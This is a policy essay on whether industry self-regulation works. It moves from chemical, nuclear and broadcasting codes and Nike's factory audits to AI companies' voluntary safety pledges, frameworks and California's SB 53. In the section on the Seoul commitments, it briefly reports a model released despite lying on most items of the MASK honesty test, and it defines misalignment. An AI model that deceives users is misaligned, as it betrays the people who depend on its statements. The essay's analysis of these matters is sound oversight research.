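The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found that membership made them less likely. This may be consistent with the pollution results. An explosion makes the news and people know whose plant it was, whereas few people notice a steady release of solvent, so companies that join a scheme to repair their reputation have more reason to prevent explosions.

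Interviews at 16 mid-sized companies suggest the same priorities. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash reports that some managers saw Responsible Care as little more than a way to document what they already did. Yet almost all the companies were doing more to involve their neighbours, and all 16 had begun auditing the carriers that moved their chemicals.

The scheme also changed how investors reacted to accidents. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 paper by Barnett and King, examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Their event study measured how far the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations moved in the five days after each accident, beyond what the wider market explained. Before Bhopal, an average accident took about 0.3% off the share price of other companies in the same line of business. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it took off about 1.1%,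 or $11 million for a company worth $1 billion. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible. Barnett and King checked whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, but the time since the disaster did not explain the change.

After 1989, an accident at a member's plant did less damage to the rest of the industry. But when another company had an accident, members' shares were no safer than non-members', so non-members got the same protection without paying for it.

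Barnett and King think the scheme worked through communication, because members ran thousands of plant tours, advertised heavily and coordinated their response to emergencies. The two did not measure how much each company communicated. If they are right, the association made accidents cost the industry less, whether or not accidents became rarer. In the earlier formula, the share of profit at stake would have fallen, so each company would have had less reason to be careful. Share prices alone don't show whether investors thought the industry had become safer or only better liked.

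### Why nuclear operators could discipline one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King). The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, after that idea, and judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

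The power of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) over its members began with inspection. Teams of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spend about two weeks at a plant watching the operators work, and return every couple of years. These visitors run reactors themselves and are hard to fool. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, had no comparable inspectors, and until 1996 only a consultant saw each member's self-assessment. The trade association's board could not embarrass companies that were falling behind because it did not know which ones they were.

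INPO graded each plant and reported its findings in confidence to the utility's chief executive, who could act on them. It also showed the grades at an annual meeting of all the chief executives. Many of them had left nuclear matters to their engineers, but now they had to explain a poor grade to peers whose opinion they cared about.

Poor grades also cost utilities money, because their mutual insurer took the grades into account when setting premiums. The insurer covered only INPO members, so a utility could not escape criticism by resigning. By contrast, a chemical company that resigned from its association lost some lobbying help and the use of the association's logo.

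The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, backed the peer pressure that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) put on its members. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. Peer pressure could fail without that backing. INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years to improve its management, but the owner replaced its top executives only after the commission closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

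The utilities also had less reason to cheat. Most were regional monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less.

It is hard to say how much INPO achieved by itself, because every operator belonged, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years. Inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had corroded almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the commission had noticed.

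### What outside checks changed

Responsible Care gradually became stricter. From 1996 the staff gave the names of lagging companies to a committee of the board, and Nash cites reports that some companies resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and show them the list. Outside reviews had been available since 1994, but they were optional, and only about half the members had completed one by July 2000. Reviewers checked, for example, whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company could keep the report private.

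The larger change came after researchers had published unflattering results. Barnett and King write that new leaders took over the programme and reportedly disciplined some members. From 2005 the association required certification by an outside auditor. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with directly helping the programme.

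Compulsory audits have replaced companies' assessments of their own performance, and auditors now visit nearly 1,200 plants. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, and sulphur oxides by 39% relative to output. The association does not compare these figures with those of non-members, the comparison that embarrassed it in 2000, so they cannot show whether the audits also made members cleaner than other companies.

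The clearest case of an association using outside checks against its own members is the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals. It started its own code in 1991. Nash reports that it ended three memberships in 1995 because the companies would not send their policies to an outside verifier, and nine more after it voted in 1998 to require on-site inspections. It kept the expelled companies' names secret, so the public could not add to the punishment.

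The distributors accepted this because their suppliers wanted it. Responsible Care required chemical makers to audit their distributors, and a distributor with a dozen suppliers could face a dozen different audits, so one common inspection saved trouble. Some manufacturers then decided that checking paperwork was not enough, and 18 of them paid for a further inspection that recorded how workers actually unloaded the trucks. A distributor that did badly could lose its supply, which is a heavier penalty than expulsion from a trade association. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners, which is easier than enforcing them on one another.

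### The distillers and the broadcasters

Enforcement is only one difficulty, because members can also abandon a joint restraint, and a court can forbid it.

American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, though no law required it. The ban lasted for decades partly because every distiller gave up the same audience, so none gained an advantage over the others. But brewers and winemakers had never joined, and they advertised on television while sales of spirits declined. In June 1996 Seagram broke the ban with a commercial for Crown Royal whisky on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. Distillers argued that the rule was unfair to them because a standard serving of spirits contains no more alcohol than a beer. President Bill Clinton criticised Seagram, but the trade association had no penalty that could make the company comply. That November the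 association dropped the ban for all its members.

Public anger still had some effect, though on broadcasters rather than distillers. The big national networks continued to refuse liquor advertisements, except for NBC, which agreed to take them in December 2001 but reversed itself within months after protests from members of Congress and health groups. Cable channels and local stations, which had less to lose, sold the airtime.

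Broadcasters had a stronger scheme. The National Association of Broadcasters introduced its Television Code in 1952, when a senator was proposing a government advisory board for the industry. About two-thirds of stations signed up, and most programmes carried the code's Seal of Good Practice. The code restricted profanity, cruelty and the portrayal of crime, and limited advertising minutes per hour. The association monitored stations twice a year, acted on complaints that came mostly from competing stations, and could suspend or expel offenders. In 1973, in response to a campaign by Action for Children's Television, it limited advertising in children's programmes to twelve minutes an hour and barred the programmes' hosts from commercials aimed at children.

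The code's limits on advertising also made it legally vulnerable. In 1979 the US Justice Department sued, arguing that they reduced the supply of advertising slots and so raised the price. Viewers got fewer interruptions, but advertisers paid more for slots and stations may have profited. In 1982 a court struck down part of the advertising rules, and the association agreed to abolish the time limits. It gave up the rest of the code in 1983. In 1990 Congress restored limits on advertising in children's programmes by statute.

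The distillers' association was too weak to make its members comply, while the broadcasters' rules were strong enough to look like a cartel's. Any group of competitors that wants to enforce a joint restraint on its own authority has to avoid both problems.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can require

The closest AI equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Every major developer of the most advanced models except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it, according to Thomas's *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). The Forum coordinates members' work on managing risk, and it can make common practices a condition of membership, as Responsible Care did. But it has no statutory authority, no company has to join, and no government body oversees it. A member that disliked a rule could leave and keep selling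 the same models.

The Forum shares some of INPO's advantages. It has few members, their engineers understand one another's systems, and one company's disaster could damage them all. But AI companies compete for customers, staff and investment in a way that the utilities did not. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting an unreleased Anthropic model would learn things useful to Google, so outsiders would probably have to do the inspections.

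Insurers may not supply the missing pressure either. Thomas points out that private nuclear insurers together offer only $500 million of cover, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and that insurers of computer networks have struggled because data about digital risks is secret and soon out of date. Regulators can apply more pressure. California's attorney general can already enforce a large developer's published safety framework, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. But neither state uses the Forum's judgement of its members, whereas the nuclear commission could use INPO's.

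If Nash is right about trading partners, AI developers will find it easier to impose rules on the businesses that build products with their models than on one another. A developer can cut off an app maker that misuses its model, but it has no such power over a rival laboratory.

### Antitrust in 2026

US competition law does not forbid rivals from writing safety standards together. In his speech *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that enforcers and courts will not accept as self-regulation an agreement that simply restricts competition or shuts out an innovative rival. He also warned against using rigid or outdated readings of the law to block well-intended schemes. According to another FTC account, enforcers became more receptive to such schemes partly because they recognised that they lacked the resources and expertise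 to fine-tune every market.

On that distinction, a shared test for whether a model can help make a weapon looks fairly safe under antitrust law, particularly if each company decides for itself what to do with the result. An agreement not to release models above a certain capability for six months looks more like the broadcasters' limit on advertising minutes, because it reduces what customers can buy.

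On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

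The subscribers will need to prove an agreement, and executives can make similar speeches without one. Still, the suit could discourage companies from even discussing joint restraint. It also complicates the idea that customers make companies careful, since these customers object that companies may become too cautious.

Altman's position is easier to defend for shared testing, and Amodei's for anything that affects when companies release models. Specialists seem to want something in between. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies would learn from guidance which conversations are safe, but it would not let them punish a competitor that refused to slow down.

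### A self-regulatory body with legal powers

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, proposes to solve both problems by statute, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as the model. FINRA governs more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Firms must belong to it to trade securities, and it can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The industry funds it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and can hear appeals. Because Congress created this arrangement, rivals can agree on standards of conduct through it without breaking antitrust law.

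For AI, Congress would set up a supervising agency and require companies above certain thresholds of computing power, revenue or research spending to join the Forum. If a new model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the company would have to run further tests before release. The Forum could suspend and fine a company that released the model without them. Technical updates to the rules could take effect immediately, though the agency could reverse them, so the rules could change faster than legislation.

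Thomas also describes a rival scheme designed to recreate the nuclear operators' shared fate. Companies that joined a government-certified private body would be protected from lawsuits, but all of them could lose that protection if the body lost its certification because of one member's lapse. Thomas doubts this would work in bodies with few members, where there would be little peer pressure.

FINRA's history shows that a self-regulator can fail to police its members. In the 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal, Nasdaq dealers supervised by FINRA's predecessor kept their margins wide by avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, all politically powerful and all with seats on the board. Thomas argues that a supervisor can watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000, and proposes adding independent directors and whistleblower protection. But a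 supervisor that depends on its members for technical knowledge may find it hard to overrule them.

The proposal also covers only catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. It leaves out job losses and copyright, which are among the harms that anger people most. Because it relies on compulsory membership and fines with the force of law, it is a formal rule that the industry helps to write, rather than a case of reputation alone restraining companies.

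### The case for self-regulation

The best argument for associations is that they can act where governments cannot or will not. King, whose research did much to expose Responsible Care's failings, still defends collective self-regulation in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*: "Firms can regulate where nations cannot." Large companies operate across borders, and some have more money than the governments that would regulate them. *Trade Associations and the Growing Role of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by BBB National Programs, which runs such schemes, adds that innovation often moves faster than legislation. Both points apply to AI, since Congress has passed no general law on advanced models and a government has little power over a laboratory in another country.

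Defenders can also say that critics judge associations too early. A scheme might attract no members if it began with inspections and expulsions, but it can start gently and tighten its rules once companies have committed themselves. Responsible Care did tighten its rules, and it also seems to have reduced serious accidents. Both pollution studies found signs that members did worse than other companies, though the data end before outside audits became compulsory.

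But the tightening took about sixteen years, from 1989 to 2005, and followed pressure from people who could measure the results. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a law required both to publish their emissions. AI developers have no similar duty to publish comparable figures on accidents and near misses.

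## Audits of codes of conduct and AI companies' pledges

In the 1990s, reports of child labour, low pay and dangerous workshops in poorer countries made Nike and other clothing and footwear brands targets of public anger. The brands owned few of the factories, so they wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers and sent auditors to check compliance. A brand should be able to enforce a code more easily than a trade association can, because it can take its orders elsewhere. If public anger can improve conduct anywhere, it should do so when it falls on a famous company with that power over its suppliers.

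### Nike's factory audits

By the mid-2000s, Nike bought from more than 800 factories in 51 countries. These factories employed over 600,000 people, while Nike itself employed about 24,000. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, used Nike's records from 1998 to 2005 to study whether its inspections had improved working conditions.

Nike measured factory conditions in two ways. A detailed audit, which relied heavily on documents and company records, gave each factory a percentage score. Local compliance managers also graded factories from A to D, drawing on all the audits and visits. The two measures moved in opposite directions, according to tables in the working-paper version (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006, same title). The average score rose from 64% to 70% at the 117 factories that Nike audited twice. But of 763 factories with more than one grade, 36%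 got a worse grade, 22% got a better one and 42% kept the same one, for an average drop of about a fifth of a grade.

Locke and colleagues suggest that the two measures captured different things. A supplier can tidy its records more easily than it can reduce overtime, so higher audit scores may partly reflect better paperwork. The lower grades may partly reflect stricter grading, since Nike's staff said the company had become more demanding. Even so, after years of visits by inspectors the researchers describe as serious and hard-working, Nike's own records did not clearly show that conditions had improved.

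A factory's location predicted its audit score better than most things Nike controlled. Scores were higher in countries with stronger legal systems, and factories in southern Asia scored about 18 percentage points below those in the Americas even after accounting for legal systems. Factories that Nike's staff visited frequently also scored higher, even when Locke and colleagues excluded visits by compliance staff. One explanation they offer is that production staff, who came to improve quality and scheduling, also improved conditions for workers.

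A later study, *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017), tested that idea at more than 300 of Nike's clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries. Nike had encouraged them to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and delays. Adoption was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in violations of labour standards, mainly those on wages and working hours, but with no change in health and safety. A supplier that schedules work better needs less overtime, so it may gain more from obeying the rules on hours than from improving ventilation.

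Auditors of corporate codes often worked for the brand or for firms that the brand or the factory paid, which gave them a reason to overlook faults. A 1997 controversy over an Ernst & Young audit of a Nike supplier in Vietnam made this conflict of interest widely known. Locke and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that there were more than 1,000 corporate codes by 2003. Some codes required fire extinguishers in different exact positions, so suppliers moved them depending on which brand's auditor was coming.

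### Wages and jobs in Indonesia

Nike's records cover only its own suppliers, so they cannot show what would have happened without public pressure. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, compared wage growth in Indonesia before and after anti-sweatshop campaigns began, both at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the regions and industries that campaigners targeted and at other plants. The campaigns led to large real wage increases at the targeted plants. An early draft, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), put the extra increase for unskilled workers at 10 to 20% between 1990 and 1996.

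At the same time, the Indonesian government doubled the real minimum wage in response to a US threat to withdraw tariff privileges from the country's exports. But the minimum wage applied to every manufacturer, whereas campaigners concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear, so the extra wage rise in those industries probably came from the campaigns. Footwear did not qualify for the tariff privileges.

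Many factories ignored the minimum wage. In the mid-1980s, production workers' average pay was above the minimum at three-quarters of plants, but by 1999 this was true of only about half. Harrison and Scorse think that some companies complied more carefully because they had seen the publicity about Nike. If they are right, fear of backlash worked partly by making companies obey a law that the state enforced poorly. It could not have worked this way where no law set a wage for campaigners to point to.

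Alongside these gains, targeted plants invested less and earned lower profits, and the smaller ones were more likely to close. Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment. They explain in their draft that surviving plants hired enough workers to offset the closures.

Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti-sweatshop activism on employment*, disputes Harrison and Scorse's finding that the campaigns did not reduce employment. He argues that the targeted firms differed from the others to begin with, so he built a comparison group whose employment had followed the same path before the campaigns. Mahmood and Powell (2024), economists who are critical of the campaigns, report in *No Sweat?* that he estimated a 29.8% fall in employment at targeted firms. That figure includes jobs lost because campaigns made firms comply with the minimum wage, whereas Harrison and Scorse tried to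 remove the effect of the higher minimum, so the two studies partly measure different things. The wage gain is better established than the absence of job losses.

After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, many brands agreed to buy only from garment factories that had joined one of two safety agreements. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, estimate that by 2016 the country had 33.3% fewer garment factories than it would otherwise have had. The estimate covers the whole reaction to the disaster, including any buyers who left the country. Some of the factories that closed may have been unsafe.

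The strongest evidence that brands can change suppliers' conduct comes from an experiment. Boudreau (2021), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, worked with 29 multinational retail and clothing companies that bought from 84 Bangladeshi factories. The brands enforced an existing legal requirement for safety committees at randomly chosen factories. Compliance and measures of safety both rose. The experiment supports Nash's view that large companies enforce rules on their trading partners more easily than on one another. The specific legal duty gave the brands something definite to check.

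### Promises and inspections

Few AI companies have a powerful buyer of this kind, so inspections may matter more. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that promised to police themselves improved. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

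Close inspection and explicit threats from regulators had opposite effects. Short and Toffel attribute this to companies' motives. A company that volunteers may believe in its promise, and inspections hold it to that promise, while a company that signs to escape punishment may care only about having signed. Regulators also watched competitors, which may have helped because a careful company then had less reason to fear that a careless one would undercut it.

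The finding on threats complicates the Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model, in which companies restrain themselves to make a law less likely. Companies may promise more when a law looks likely but then do less of what they promised. However, the facilities studied already had to obey binding pollution limits, and the study measured what self-policing added. AI companies made their 2023 pledges without comparable rules or inspectors.

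### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangerous abilities by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
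- protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which allow anyone who steals them to run a copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The three-page text did not say what would count as keeping these promises, and nobody was responsible for checking. The July version also covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so, read literally, it might not have applied to an early signatory's model that only matched its rivals'.

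Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise on risks to society, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two researchers separately decided whether documents the company had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had kept that part of its promise. If they found no such document, the company scored zero on that indicator. The researchers agreed on 76% of the pairs and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

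The average score was 53%, or 16 of 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' usual practices already fitted the commitments better.

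Inflection, a start-up that signed in July 2023, scored 36.7%, below the average for companies that signed later. The other six early signatories were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time, and they averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Company size or Forum membership therefore predicts the score better than the date of signing. The Forum's published guidance may have helped its members comply, but large laboratories also have more staff to write documents.

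The commitment on model weights had the lowest average score, 17%. The text of the results gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM. Anthropic was the only company to describe a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Some of the zeros matter little, because several signatories mainly build products on other companies' models and have few valuable weights to protect.

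### What public disclosure can miss

A zero may mean a company did nothing, or that it acted but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, promised publication. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail, and some information they share with governments may have to stay secret. But at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping attackers.

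Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with organisations that fight child abuse, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some of that abuse. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

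The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed. A laboratory that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 would get the same credit as one that started because of the pledge. Nike's data at least let researchers follow the same factories over time.

The companies' own accounts were more favourable. Miller's *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (2024) collected updates from the seven original signatories, all of which said they were testing their systems before release. Ben Buchanan, then the Biden administration's special adviser on AI, said the companies had kept their promise to publish a report with each major new system. But none of the updates mentioned an audit, and former employees gave senators a less favourable account. David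 Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's responsible AI team, said the teams he had worked in no longer existed. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, said companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing.

Wang and colleagues found documents showing that trust and safety teams had real authority at only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection. Harris's account suggests that this low score reflects more than a lack of documentation. However, he and Saunders had both left their companies and become critics of self-regulation.

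### Pledges that pay and pledges that cost

Whether companies documented a promise depended heavily on what they gained from it. The table lists six indicators, with counts from Wang and colleagues. What the companies gained is a matter of interpretation.

| Promise | Companies credited, of 16 | Gain from doing it | Gain from publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | Helps customers use the product | High, since it is also advertising |
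| Join a body that shares information | 16 | Contacts and advice | Good publicity at little cost |
| Red-team for every risk named in the pledge | 2 | Fewer disasters, but slower releases | Mixed, since the results may alarm people |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | Expert testing, at the price of some control | Modest |
| Detect threats from the company's own staff | 1 | High, since it protects a valuable asset | Low, since it may help thieves |
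| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 | Little | Some goodwill |

All 16 companies joined an information-sharing body, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which was then the government's AI testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. Joining the consortium required less of the companies, but it allowed all of them to claim that they were sharing information.

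A company that spent billions of dollars on a model has strong reason to protect it from rivals, so it probably does more to prevent theft by insiders than it publishes. The low score on this measure is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of neglect. Silence about testing for every named risk is more suspicious, because a company that had done this expensive work would normally want credit for it. Companies also have reasons to avoid such testing, since it slows a release and may produce alarming results.

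Self-interest does not explain every score. Programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws need publicity to work, and they save a company the work of finding those flaws itself, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. Costly promises can also succeed. The wage increases in Indonesia cost factory owners money, but workers and campaigners could check the amounts, and the brands cared about what the campaigners said. The cost of a promise matters most when outsiders cannot check whether the company has kept it.

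### The Seoul commitments and the record in 2026

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading AI companies made more specific promises. They would publish safety frameworks that set risk thresholds and say what they would do if a model crossed one. Gallagher describes what followed in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, a group that tracks breaches of these policies and changes to them. Because the group looks for breaches, its list does not show how often companies comply, but it does show how they interpret their own rules when those rules conflict with a product launch.

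xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller framework in August, six months after its own deadline. The new framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, scored 49%. A precise limit made the first breach easy to see, but it also gave the company a number to stay just under.

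In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity ability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It then called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, which OpenAI says it cannot yet measure robustly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the wording clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

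The dispute with Google concerned missing documentation. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On 12 February 2026 the company released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When The Midas Project asked about evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release it published Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, so people used that model for seven days before its documentation appeared. Google has not confirmed this.

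The International AI Safety Report 2026, guided by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to Gallagher, it found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. Most large developers now have a framework, as the Seoul pledge required, so the weak points are what the frameworks require and who decides whether a company has complied.

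### How a published promise acquires legal force

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also break the law if the promise misled its customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. Under the commission's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. A first finding usually leads to an order to stop, and a company that disobeys it can face large fines.

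In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike under the state's consumer laws, alleging that it had made false statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its statements because they were part of a public debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that they were commercial speech, which consumer law can regulate. Nike settled the following year and agreed to pay $1.5 million to a body that monitors labour conditions.

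Deception law works best on statements of fact. "We test every model for biological risk before release" is either true or false, whereas "we are committed to safety" commits a company to almost nothing. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, which fits the earlier prediction that companies planning to cut corners will avoid precise pledges. A case may also fail if the promise protects bystanders, because someone who buys a chatbot to write emails may not choose it for its defences against bioterrorism. Miller reported in 2024 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had complained to the commission that OpenAI had not met its reporting commitments or tested its systems properly. The commission does not have to act on such complaints.

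California's SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, whether or not a customer was misled. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a dispute like the one over Deep Think could now depend on what the law counts as a new model.

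Under SB 53, the state enforces a framework that the company itself writes. Anthropic already had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy that tied specific safeguards to specific model abilities. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept the detailed policy as a voluntary one, and in February 2026 it dropped that policy's promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

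Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise commitments, which is to be expected when a law attaches penalties only to what a company puts in a particular document. The arrangement can be defended, because a company that faced fines for every sentence of its most ambitious policy might publish a less ambitious one. Anthropic could still face a claim under the ban on false statements or under consumer law if it misled people about whether it was following its voluntary policy.

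The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion, at which $1 million is about 26 minutes' revenue. In the earlier formula, that fine would hardly change the result for a laboratory that expected to gain weeks on a rival. A public finding by the attorney general might have more effect, because it would replace an argument between a company and its critics with an official judgement that customers, staff and investors could act on.

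Critics and defenders disagree about who should write the standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball counts SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a strength, making the common argument that the technology changes quickly. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers should not write technical rules, but objects to letting companies write the rules they must follow. She points to accounting, where a non-profit board writes the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board. Without something similar for AI, the audits that Illinois will require could be as shallow as Responsible Care's early outside reviews, because an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its framework even if the framework requires very little.

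## Experiments and surveys on professional norms about using AI

Professions write codes of conduct too, and their members can ignore them as easily as companies ignore theirs. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, has a code of ethics. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether that code affected the choices of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants responded to 11 short stories that each posed an ethical choice, and some were told to consider the code when they answered. Those participants answered no differently from the rest.

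A single reminder is a weak test of a code meant to guide a whole career, and nobody's job depended on the answers. Participants who already knew of a news story about similar misconduct were less likely to say they would do the same, according to Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. That group was very small, and people who follow such stories may already be more scrupulous. Still, the result suggests that developers learn more from what happened to somebody else than from a list of principles. Experiments on AI since then have mostly measured how people react to a colleague who uses it.

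### The penalty for admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In each one, participants trusted a person or company less if they learned that it had used AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, according to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had checked it. It fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use.

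Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) examines why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. The half who also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less (d = 0.46), which researchers usually call a small to medium effect. They thought his way of working was less typical of managers, and so thought him less committed and less sincere. A dismissal letter calls for unusual care, so the loss of trust may be smaller for routine work. If AI use reduces trust because it is unusual, the effect should also shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

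Colleagues may also doubt how hard AI users work. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with more than 4,400 people. In the first, 497 participants imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary one, and those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent. In the second, 1,215 participants read about employees who got help from AI, from a coworker or from nobody. They rated the AI users lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

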